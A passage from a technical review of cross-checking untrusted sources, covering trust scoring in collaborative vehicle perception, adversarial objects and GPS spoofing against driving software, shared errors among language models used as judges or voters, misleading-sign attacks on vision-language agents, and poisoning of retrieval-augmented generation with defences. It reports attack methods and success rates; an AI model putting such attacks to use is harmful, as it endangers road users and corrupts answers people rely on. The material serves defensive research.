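A lower cut-off also had a drawback. At 0.3, another vehicle blocked the honest witness's view before the attacker's score had fallen far enough, and the score rose again until a second honest vehicle reached the junction. At 0.5, the main problem was false alarms about the two honest vehicles when their views overlapped, probably because the detection software made mistakes in the busier scene.

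When one sender had its own position and orientation wrong, errors below 0.4 m and 10 degrees usually went undetected. With position errors of 0.40 to 0.45 m in each direction, only the comparison with the receiving car's own view detected the fault. When only one accurate and one faulty vehicle were present, comparing their free space was often inconclusive because neither could be assumed correct, as expected from the bound for two sources.

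The T-junction test needed only one honest witness because the method assumes that attackers invent vehicles rather than hide them. When one sender reports an object on ground that another calls free, and there is no conflict in the other direction, the method lowers the score of the sender that reported the object. This is right for invented vehicles. But if an attacker hides a real vehicle by calling its location free, the rule penalises the honest sender that reported it. Redmill and Srinivasan say that handling attacks of this kind would require at least two honest vehicles with overlapping views.

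### A method that trusts no vehicle in advance

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that the car's own sensors are honest, since an attacker can feed false returns to its lidar. Their method, PRBI, compares each frame of pooled detections with the previous one. The similarity between two frames is

$$J = \frac{M}{D_t + D_{t-1} - M}$$

where $D_t$ and $D_{t-1}$ are the numbers of objects detected in the two frames and $M$ is the number that match. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. It averaged about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

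When the similarity drops, PRBI looks for the vehicles responsible:

1. It splits the vehicles into two groups, with the most suspicious ones together.
2. It pools each group's data separately and compares the result with the last good frame.
3. It credits every member of a group that passes. A group containing an attacker should fail, so attackers collect no credit.
4. It estimates the number of attackers from the share of checks passed, then regroups the vehicles for the next frame.

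The estimate corrects itself. If it is too low, some attackers remain among the supposedly honest vehicles, that group keeps failing, and the estimate rises.

Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on simulated data with five vehicles. It averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 and 6.7 for two earlier methods. It identified all the attackers, even when four of the five vehicles were malicious. In most settings it misclassified no honest vehicles, but when two of the five vehicles were attackers, it misclassified 6% of the honest ones. In one set of tests with two attackers, average precision fell from 80.7% to 17.0% under attack, and PRBI raised it to 68.9%, compared with 56.4% for a car using only its own sensors. Across three types of attack, PRBI recovered 79.4% to 86.9% of the lost accuracy.

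The method can find four attackers among five vehicles, more than the $2q$ bound seems to allow, because it also relies on a first frame that it assumes is entirely correct. Every later comparison depends on that frame, so an attacker who is active from the start could corrupt the reference.

The similarity score also covers the whole scene, so PRBI is poorly suited to a case like Helmond's. If a scene has ten objects and an attacker adds one pedestrian, the similarity is still 10/11, or 0.91, which looks like normal driving. The attacks in the tests, however, damaged detection across the scene. The estimate also takes longer to settle in larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

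### An honest vehicle that appears to lie

Trust scores treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TrustFlip that exploits this. The attacker puts an object on the road. Its shape looks different to lidar from different sides, so most vehicles detect it but the targeted vehicle does not. The targeted vehicle truthfully reports what its sensors show, but it appears to the others to be hiding the object. Signatures and secure hardware offer no protection, because the attacker doesn't hack any vehicle or send any false messages.

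The team tested TrustFlip against several defences, using simulated traffic and recorded data from real vehicles. It succeeded most often against MATE, the trust estimator that traces rays to work out what each vehicle should see. The honest vehicle's trust fell below the threshold in 87.76% of simulated scenarios, compared with 12.93% when an ordinary car replaced the special object. On the recorded data, the rates were 55.16% and 27.78%, so MATE often distrusted honest vehicles even without an attack. Collaborative Anomaly Detection and MADE, which exclude a suspect from the current frame, reached wrongful-blame rates of about 50% in simulation.

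The team scanned full-size prototypes with a real lidar on a closed road, and these also looked different from the rear and the side. All the vehicles were stationary, so the scans confirm how the objects appear to lidar but do not test the whole attack in traffic.

When the attacker could choose favourable scenarios, average precision fell by up to 13 percentage points. Across the full set of simulated scenarios, the largest loss was 6.0 points, in a different test against a defence called LUCIA. LUCIA suppressed the honest vehicle in 32.9% of frames with the object and 31.7% with an ordinary car, so most of that loss probably had another cause, such as the object being hard to detect. A test on normal scenes better measures how much wrongful exclusion can reduce average precision. When the team removed one honest vehicle's data from every frame, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points,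 depending on the detection system.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called TrustReflect. Each vehicle runs the defence on its own data before sending it and marks any suspicious-looking area as uncertain. Receivers leave the marked areas out of their trust calculations. TrustReflect reduced successful attacks by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. For MATE, the highest attack success rate fell from 87.76% to 28.57%.

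The remedy also lets a dishonest sender leave a real pedestrian out of its messages without losing trust, by marking the area as uncertain. The sender cannot use the mark to invent a pedestrian, because receivers discard its data about any area it marks. The team leaves such omissions outside its threat model.

The results suggest a trade-off between catching false objects and avoiding wrongful blame. A defence that reacts strongly to one disputed object can catch a single invented pedestrian, but an attacker can more easily make it blame an honest vehicle. ROBOSAC, which measures agreement across the whole scene, mostly resisted TrustFlip because one object barely affected its score. For the same reason, it would probably miss a single invented pedestrian. A low rate of wrongful blame may therefore mean only that the defence gives little weight to individual objects.

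Part of the problem is that these defences reject too much. In a TrustFlip scene, the targeted vehicle is wrong about one object, and a majority vote correctly identifies that error. The harm comes when the defence also discards everything else the vehicle reports. A car can avoid much of this harm by discarding only the reports that the evidence shows to be wrong.

### From dropping a measurement to banning a sender

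The narrowest response is to drop only the disputed measurement until the readings agree again, as the Helmond detector does in simulation. This suits faults and one-off errors, but a persistent attacker can try again with every new object.

Lowering trust in a sender affects all its reports, which protects against repeated attacks but risks losing good data. Permanently excluding a sender, as in the Ohio State simulation, is hard to justify after a few seconds of conflict because honest vehicles can easily disagree. Warning other vehicles lets them benefit from a correct decision, but a mistake spreads just as quickly.

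Reporting the sender to a central authority has the widest effect, because the authority may revoke the sender's certificate, but it cannot verify the reporter's sensor readings. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CATS*, describe a system that tries to make such reports usable by collecting them from many vehicles. A receiving car votes for a sender when its own sensors confirm the sender's message, votes against it when they contradict the message, and does not vote if something blocks the view.

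The authority then places each vehicle in one of three states. Other vehicles can use a trusted vehicle's data for driving. An untrusted vehicle can keep broadcasting, but other vehicles only check its data, which lets it earn back trust. A banned vehicle can neither share data nor vote.

Banning a vehicle takes longer than marking it as untrusted. The authority divides time into windows and gives a vehicle a warning flag if anyone votes against it during a window. It bans the vehicle if another negative vote arrives in a later window before the flag expires. To limit false accusations, each vehicle can vote against only one other vehicle in a set period. The authority also requires a recent signed message from the accused, as evidence that the voter was nearby.

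In simulations of traffic in two cities, this reduced the number of bad messages by an average factor of 230 compared with other approaches, but blocked 4.2 times as many good ones. Asavisanu and colleagues consider that a minor drawback. Whether they are right depends on what the blocked messages contain, since losing ten reports of a car in plain view matters less than losing one report of a child behind a van.

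CATS rates vehicles. If it rated a roadside unit, the authority could collect plenty of votes, because thousands of cars may pass the same unit, but a wrongful ban would deprive all those cars of the unit's warnings. The votes would mostly concern places that passing cars can see, so they would give little evidence about the unit's reports from the hidden crossing.

### The costs of the two mistakes

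A car about to reach a crossing cannot wait for an authority to decide which source is wrong. It has to act on a report that may be false, and the harm from a mistake depends on the report's content.

| Report | If the car wrongly rejects a true report | If the car wrongly accepts a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | It may hit the pedestrian | It brakes for nobody and risks a rear-end collision |
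| Crossing is empty | It slows down unnecessarily | It may hit a pedestrian it was told was not there |

Let $P$ be the probability that the reported pedestrian is real, $C_h$ the expected harm from driving on if so, and $C_b$ the expected harm from braking if nobody is there. Braking is the better choice when

$$P\,C_h > (1-P)\,C_b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_h}$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever $P$ exceeds about 1%. This means responding to many warnings that are probably false. When the car receives a report that the crossing is empty, it should keep its speed only if it is about 99% sure that the report is correct.

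Using a single trust threshold for both kinds of report ignores this difference. Redmill and Srinivasan chose their cut-off of 0.5 because of how well it separated attackers from honest vehicles, and did not consider the consequences of each kind of mistake on the road. When a sender's score is low, a car could instead stop relying on its reports of empty road but still slow down for its warnings.

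An attacker can exploit this caution by inventing dangers. In an example that Asavisanu and colleagues staged, the invented danger was a car running a red light. If a roadside unit sends such warnings all day, $P$ eventually falls below the level at which hard braking makes sense.

Slowing down gently is often better than braking hard or ignoring the warning, because the car does not have to decide immediately which source is wrong. Suppose the disputed pedestrian is 40 m ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. If it brakes at a mild 2 m/s², it slows to 30 km/h in about 31 m. It can then stop in another 8.5 m, just short of the crossing, assuming a half-second reaction time and hard braking at 8 m/s². By the time it has slowed to 30 km/h, its own sensors may have a clear view past the parked van. If nobody is there, the false warning has delayed the car by only a few seconds. If the warning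 arrives when the car is only 20 m away, there is almost no room to slow gently first, because a full stop from 50 km/h already takes about 19 m with the same reaction time and hard braking.

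## Sensor feeds read by learned models, and the errors they share

When a car checks a roadside report against its own sensors, it mostly relies on neural networks to identify objects, such as pedestrians, in camera pixels and lidar points. An attacker who fools these networks corrupts the data the report is checked against without touching the radio message. Adding a second type of sensor should make this harder, but only if the same trick does not fool both. Using one language model to check another relies on a similar assumption, that the two will not make the same mistakes, and researchers have measured how often it fails.

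### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Self-driving systems usually combine a camera with lidar because the two have different weaknesses. The camera records colour but does not measure distance directly, while lidar measures distance but captures little surface detail. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that one neural network typically finds objects in the images and another finds them in the lidar points. A further network or a set of fixed rules then merges the results. As a defence against attacks, this design relies on at least one source being right.

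The team broke that assumption by changing an object's shape. A sticker can confuse a camera but barely affects lidar, whereas changing the shape alters both the camera image and the lidar points. The researchers took digital models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted their surfaces until the software missed the objects in both kinds of data. The altered cone looks slightly worn or broken.

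| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | The fused system missed them in over 91% of cases |
| 3D-printed object, lidar on a real car | Lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with a real camera and lidar | Both missed it at 85% to 90% of 20 positions |
| Simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo system | The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, and never hit a normal one |

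These results assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detection software, though objects designed for one system still fooled others about 75% of the time. A separate emergency brake that uses radar might prevent the crash, but a third sensor type doesn't guarantee protection either. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a later study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once.

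Such an object could also make an honest roadside unit fail the cross-check. If the unit's camera detects the cone and the car's software does not, the unit appears to have reported an obstacle that isn't there, much as TrustFlip makes an honest vehicle look dishonest.

### Comparing lidar scans between vehicles

The altered cone still reflects laser light, so the raw scan contains points where it stands. The error occurs when the network fails to recognise those points as an object. A check can therefore look for points that the network has not assigned to any object.

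In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose such a check using scans from neighbouring cars. The car looks in a neighbour's scan for points matching each obstacle it detects. If the neighbour has a clear view but its scan has no points there, the car treats the obstacle as false. The car then removes the ground and all recognised obstacles from its own scan. If points remain, it concludes that an attacker is hiding something, either by firing a laser at the lidar or with a specially shaped object. The car avoids the area that both vehicles' scans mark as occupied or hidden.

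The team simulated two cars 20 m apart in four scenarios: one without an attack, one with a false obstacle, and two in which false laser returns hid a pedestrian. The method gave the right answer each time, but four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. None included a specially shaped object, so the rule for objects like the cone remains untested.

The neighbour adds a second viewpoint but uses the same type of sensor. This works against laser attacks because current equipment can aim at only one lidar at a time. But like Collaborative Anomaly Detection, the method depends on the shared data being genuine. A falsified scan showing an empty road would make the car remove a real pedestrian from the region it avoids.

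### How false satellite signals took over a fused position

Fusion and checking use the same sensors for different purposes. Fusion combines all the readings into one estimate, giving more weight to those that seem accurate. A check keeps one source separate and compares it with the others. Many engineers expected fusion to provide protection as well, since one false source can't determine the result.

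*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the software that Baidu's Apollo used to work out a car's position. The software combined GPS, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and lidar scans matched to a stored map. The attacker follows the car and transmits false satellite signals stronger than the real ones.

The software used a Kalman filter with a test for outliers. For one coordinate, the filter rejects a reading if

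$$\frac{r^2}{P + R} > 3.841$$

where $r$ is the residual, and $P$ and $R$ are again the variances of the prediction and the sensor noise. The filter therefore accepts any disagreement up to $1.96\sqrt{P+R}$. Both this limit and the Kalman gain, $P/(P+R)$, grow when the filter is unsure of its prediction. The following illustration assumes GPS noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

| Uncertainty of the prediction | Largest GPS disagreement accepted | Kalman gain | Largest shift from one reading |
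|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 22 cm | 0.2 | 4 cm |
| 30 cm | 62 cm | 0.9 | 56 cm |

When a filter's uncertainty is high, it accepts larger errors and follows them more closely. Once the estimate has moved far enough, accurate lidar positions no longer match it, and the test rejects them as outliers. The researchers call this a take-over effect. A large roadside error similarly made healthy sensors look faulty in the Helmond simulation, but here the false source can keep control of the estimate.

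Fusion helped most of the time. The researchers searched recorded drives for the strongest possible attack at each moment, and 71% of these attacks moved the estimate by less than 50 cm. A car on a local road has to drift about 90 cm to leave the road and 2.4 m to enter the oncoming lane. *Cyber-Attacks against AI Stack in Autonomous Driving & Intelligent Transportation*, a set of slides by co-author Chen, adds that attacks on noise-free artificial data never moved the estimate more than 7.6 cm. With real data, however, an attacker could reach every goal in 13% of time windows.

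An attacker cannot predict those windows but can wait for one. The team's attack starts with a small false offset and increases it rapidly once the car begins to drift. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, the attack forced the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen from earlier trials, the average rates were lower, at 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

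### Checking the position with lane lines and a language model

A later defence, described in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), uses the camera as a separate check. Many ordinary cars already detect lane lines to stay centred in their lane. The defence compares the car's position in the lane, as measured by the camera, with its position according to the fused estimate. On recorded drives, the check detected every attack before the car reached a lane boundary and raised no false alarms. The car then stopped within its lane. Tests with a real vehicle-sized chassis gave similar results.

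Lane lines were useful as a reference because the fusion software did not use them. If it had used them, the attack might already have exploited moments when lane detection was weak. The researchers also tried predicting the car's motion from its steering and speed commands, as some drones do, but this check performed little better than guessing.

Lane lines often disappear at intersections, where a car would receive many roadside messages. The missing lines mattered little for the earlier attack, because only 15 of its 1,813 starting points led to success on a stretch without lines. Lane lines also don't reveal position errors in the direction of travel. If false GPS placed the car 5 m too far forward, its place in the lane would look normal, but every roadside report would seem to be 5 m off. The team did not consider an attacker who fools the car's positioning and its lane camera at the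 same time.

A newer method checks what the car is doing rather than its exact position. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) feed the front camera's images and the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The model identifies the manoeuvre, such as a right turn, and the system raises an alarm if satellite positioning implies a different one.

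The team recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and edited the satellite positions to create attacks. Training the models on driving data from elsewhere raised their F1 scores from 23–32% to 94–95%. The trained models detected every false turn and every case where the reported position moved while the car stood still. They were 88% to 93% accurate when the reported position froze while the car kept moving.

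The untrained models had the same camera images and motion data, so independent evidence was not enough, and the model also had to learn how to compare it with the satellite data. Even then, the method does not cover slow drifts like the Apollo attack, since a car gradually moving sideways still appears to be driving straight. It also doesn't cover attacks that make the camera, motion sensors and satellite data all agree.

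### Misleading signs and altered sensor data

Agents that interpret their surroundings with vision-language models can also read text that an attacker puts there. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed misleading signs in the agents' view. The signs changed the agent's decision in up to 95.5% of cases when it tracked objects from the air, 81.8% when it drove and 72.8% when it chose a landing place for a drone. On a real robotic vehicle, the attack succeeded in up to 87% of cases or slightly more.

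A second type of sensor helps little here. The camera shows the sign accurately, and lidar could at most confirm that a sign is there. Neither sensor can determine whether the agent should follow it. The agent can't just ignore all signs, because a right-turn sign may mark the way around a roadblock.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with both helpful and misleading signs. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Six existing defences also suppressed many helpful signs. The team's own defence uses separate agents to interpret the scene and decide what to do, and judges whether each sign is reliable in its context. It preserved more than 95% of helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. It achieved this by processing the same visual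 input differently, without adding a sensor.

When an attacker changes only a description of sensor data, the data themselves provide a more direct check. Some systems convert motion readings from a phone or watch into text, and a language model uses the text to identify the wearer's activity. If an attacker changes the text, the system may report a fall as normal walking. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks cut accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%. Defences that examined only the text raised it to only 58%.

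Their system also tests whether the text matches the motion data. Across 15 attacks, five activity-recognition systems and three datasets, it cut attack success by 30% on average and detected attacks with 85% accuracy. These figures don't isolate the benefit of this test, because the system also cleans the input and tries to repair altered instructions. Some attacks changed the motion signal itself, so the text derived from it could match the false data.

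### The effective number of independent sources

A second source was most useful when the attack could not affect it. False satellite signals do not change the lane lines a vehicle detects, but a change in a cone's shape affects both the camera and lidar. The number of sensors therefore matters less than how often they are wrong at the same time.

For everyday errors, statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If $n$ sources have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

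$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ unrelated sources would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | Calculation for three sources | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 / 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.96 | 3 / 2.92 | 1.03 |

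Adding more sources soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between sources. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The correlation must also be measured under the conditions in which the system will use the sources. A camera and a lidar may have almost unrelated errors in normal driving and still both miss the altered cone, so a correlation measured without attacks gives little information about that case.

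The value of 0.96 comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three gave advice on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. Their majority was right in 59.9% of cases, whereas 64.9% would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same calculation, a single model would be right about 60% of the time, so using three models barely improved accuracy.

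Stock prices are an extreme case because no model can foresee most of what moves them. If three models all recommend buying a stock and its price falls, all three are wrong. Questions with known answers are a better test of how often language models make the same mistake.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

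| Ranking | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. This weakens the common practice of using one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

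*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap among newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The models had no internet access or other tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

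A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not produce the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

That conclusion is too strong. The average model scored about 0.75 and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so for someone who didn't know which model was best, voting would have been better than choosing one at random. But shared errors removed much of the potential gain. If 15 models with an accuracy of 0.75 made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

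Some of the shared errors came from the questions rather than the models. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one contained a mistake. A different model would probably have failed on these too, but providing the missing document might have helped all the models.

### Whether different developers reduce the overlap

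Choosing models from different developers somewhat reduces the errors they share. On the Hugging Face ranking, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

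The benefit of using different models is clearest when compared with asking one model several times. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them brought almost no improvement. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 for correct items and 0.60 for incorrect ones.

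These correlations describe an underlying score that the researchers inferred from yes-or-no votes, so they do not fit directly into the formula for the effective number. Li and Hai instead calculate the error that remains when the number of voters grows without limit:

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is each model's accuracy and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would leave an error of about 14%, removing less than a third of the original 20% error.

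After accounting for capability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on shared errors for items answered incorrectly. The Colombian test also suggests that capability matters more than the developer, since Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Lower correlation is useful only if it reduces the number of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate that number from the models' error rates on false claims, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

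$$\text{shared false acceptances} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the tests, simple classifiers judged claims by reading the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If both error rates are 20%, the formula predicts that this change would reduce shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%.

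The measured benefit was even smaller. Shared false acceptances were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of classifier, but 8.4% within and 8.9% across with another. Accuracy is therefore a better guide than the developer's name when choosing a second model as a checker. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the effective-number formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

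When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, as with sensors. Agreement is weaker evidence, since in the tests of the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Gorbett and colleagues found some of these errors without an answer key by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share at least one error. These contradictions showed that at least 11% of the claims both models accepted were false. Like the conflicting-green rule at Helmond, the test finds only contradictions. If both models accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

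## Checking retrieved documents against one another

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can check the documents it retrieves against one another. If nine web pages list Everest as the highest mountain and one lists Mount Fuji, the one is probably wrong. But text is harder to compare than positions on a road, because the difference between two statements can't be measured in metres. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", for example, are the same answer in different words.

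### Answering from each document separately

A simple RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single false passage can affect how the model interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG that limits this influence:

1. It splits the passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question from each group alone.
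2. It extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
3. It gives the model the question and the most frequent keywords, without the passages, and asks for a final answer.

If six passages form three groups and the model answers from each group separately, one false passage can corrupt only one of the three answers. A second version combines the model's next-word probabilities instead of keywords. No probability can exceed 1, so one group's influence is limited in this version too.

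This limit lets the team calculate a certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system will answer correctly whatever an attacker writes in a set number of passages. Most tests allowed one malicious passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

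The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. Honest passages that do not answer the question don't count.

### A graph of contradictions

A handful of keywords is a poor basis for a long answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, therefore keep whole documents and remove only those that conflict with the rest:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. The software drops any document that leads to the answer "I don't know".
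2. A language-inference model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, tests every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the pair conflicts.
3. The software draws a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins each conflicting pair.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
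5. The language model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

The probability of contradiction replaces the residual used in a vehicle's check. The exact threshold matters less than it does for sensors, because the probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. Twenty documents have about a million subsets, and a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

The paper's example has five documents, two of them corrupted. The invented answers below give the same result if documents 4 and 5 are the corrupted ones.

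| Document, by search rank | Answer | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everest | 4 |
| 2 | Mount Everest | 4 |
| 3 | Everest, in the Himalayas | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Mount Fuji | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Everest or Mount Fuji | 3 |

The tester has missed the conflict between document 5 and the first two, so two sets of three documents appear free of conflict, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. No set of four does, because documents 3 and 5 conflict and document 4 conflicts with every honest document. The software chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. If their ranks were swapped, it would have kept document 5, which is corrupted.

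### What the two guarantees require

If the tester makes no mistakes, the method works whenever fewer than half of the documents are corrupted. Suppose $k'$ of $k$ documents are corrupted. The $k-k'$ uncorrupted documents do not conflict, so they form a valid set. Every corrupted document conflicts with every uncorrupted one, so a valid set that includes a corrupted document has no uncorrupted ones and at most $k'$ members. When $k' < k/2$, the set of uncorrupted documents is therefore the largest valid set. The same limit applies to sensors, where a car needs more than $2q$ sources to identify $q$ false ones.

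With an imperfect tester, the theorem assumes that at most one fifth of the documents are corrupted. Let $m$ be the number of honest documents, $\epsilon_1$ the probability that the tester wrongly finds a conflict between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it misses a conflict between an honest and a corrupted one. The theorem requires

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

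for some small constants $\mu$ (below ½) and $\delta$ (below 1), where $e \approx 2.718$. The probability that the chosen set contains no corrupted document then approaches 1 exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With ten documents, two of them corrupted, and $\mu = 0.25$, the tester must wrongly flag no more than about 3% of honest pairs and miss no more than about 23% of real conflicts. The limit on wrong flags becomes stricter as the list gets longer, because a longer list has more pairs of honest documents that the tester could flag.

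It is unclear whether the tester meets these limits. It classified about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. These scores combine several kinds of error, so they don't give $\epsilon_1$ or $\epsilon_2$ directly, but they are low enough to raise doubt. The proof also assumes that the tester's errors are independent, but an attacker's wording that hides a conflict with one honest answer will probably hide conflicts with similar answers too.

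Simulations that also assumed independent errors were more encouraging. The tester wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real conflicts. The chance that a corrupted document entered a largest set stayed near zero when up to about three of ten documents, or seven of 20, were corrupted.

### Results with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues tested three small language models on questions and short biographies. In the tests below, GPT-4o-mini received ten search results, and the attack replaced one of them with fabricated text supporting a wrong answer.

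| Method | News questions, no attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked last | Biographies, no attack | False document ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81 | 75 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 | 79 |

Another language model scored the biographies out of 100. RobustRAG resisted the attack but wrote much poorer biographies. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG reduced performance very little. A false document did more harm at the top of the list because the method favours higher-ranked documents when sets tie.

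For longer lists, the software draws 20 samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents, and checks the answers from these samples for contradictions. With 50 search results, a malicious document was selected for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it ranked last. The team also tried an attack that used the wording "A or B", as in document 5 above. This raised the selection rate for a first-ranked malicious document from 61% to 72%, but accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the answer that the non-malicious documents also supported.

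### Comparing documents as vectors

Two methods from 2026 convert each document into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and look for the majority among these vectors instead of testing pairs of answers.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 groups of three. It joins the three documents' vectors in each group and looks for the group that lies closest to more than half of the groups. The language model then receives a weighted average of that group's vectors.

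This requires a majority of honest groups, which is harder to achieve than a majority of honest documents. With $K$ documents, $\varepsilon$ of them false, and groups of size $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

If one of eight documents is false, 35 of the 56 possible groups of three contain no false documents, but if two are false, only 20 do. Even in a very long list, most groups of three contain no false documents only if less than about 21% of the documents are false.

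The main tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, which rounds down to one document in eight. With the model Mistral-7B and a common attack, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 46% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, while PRA-RAG did so for 1%. PRA-RAG also raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. On HotpotQA, where a question often needs facts from several documents, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer in 3% of cases and the right answer in 37%. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer in 24% of cases there, but the right answer in 56%.

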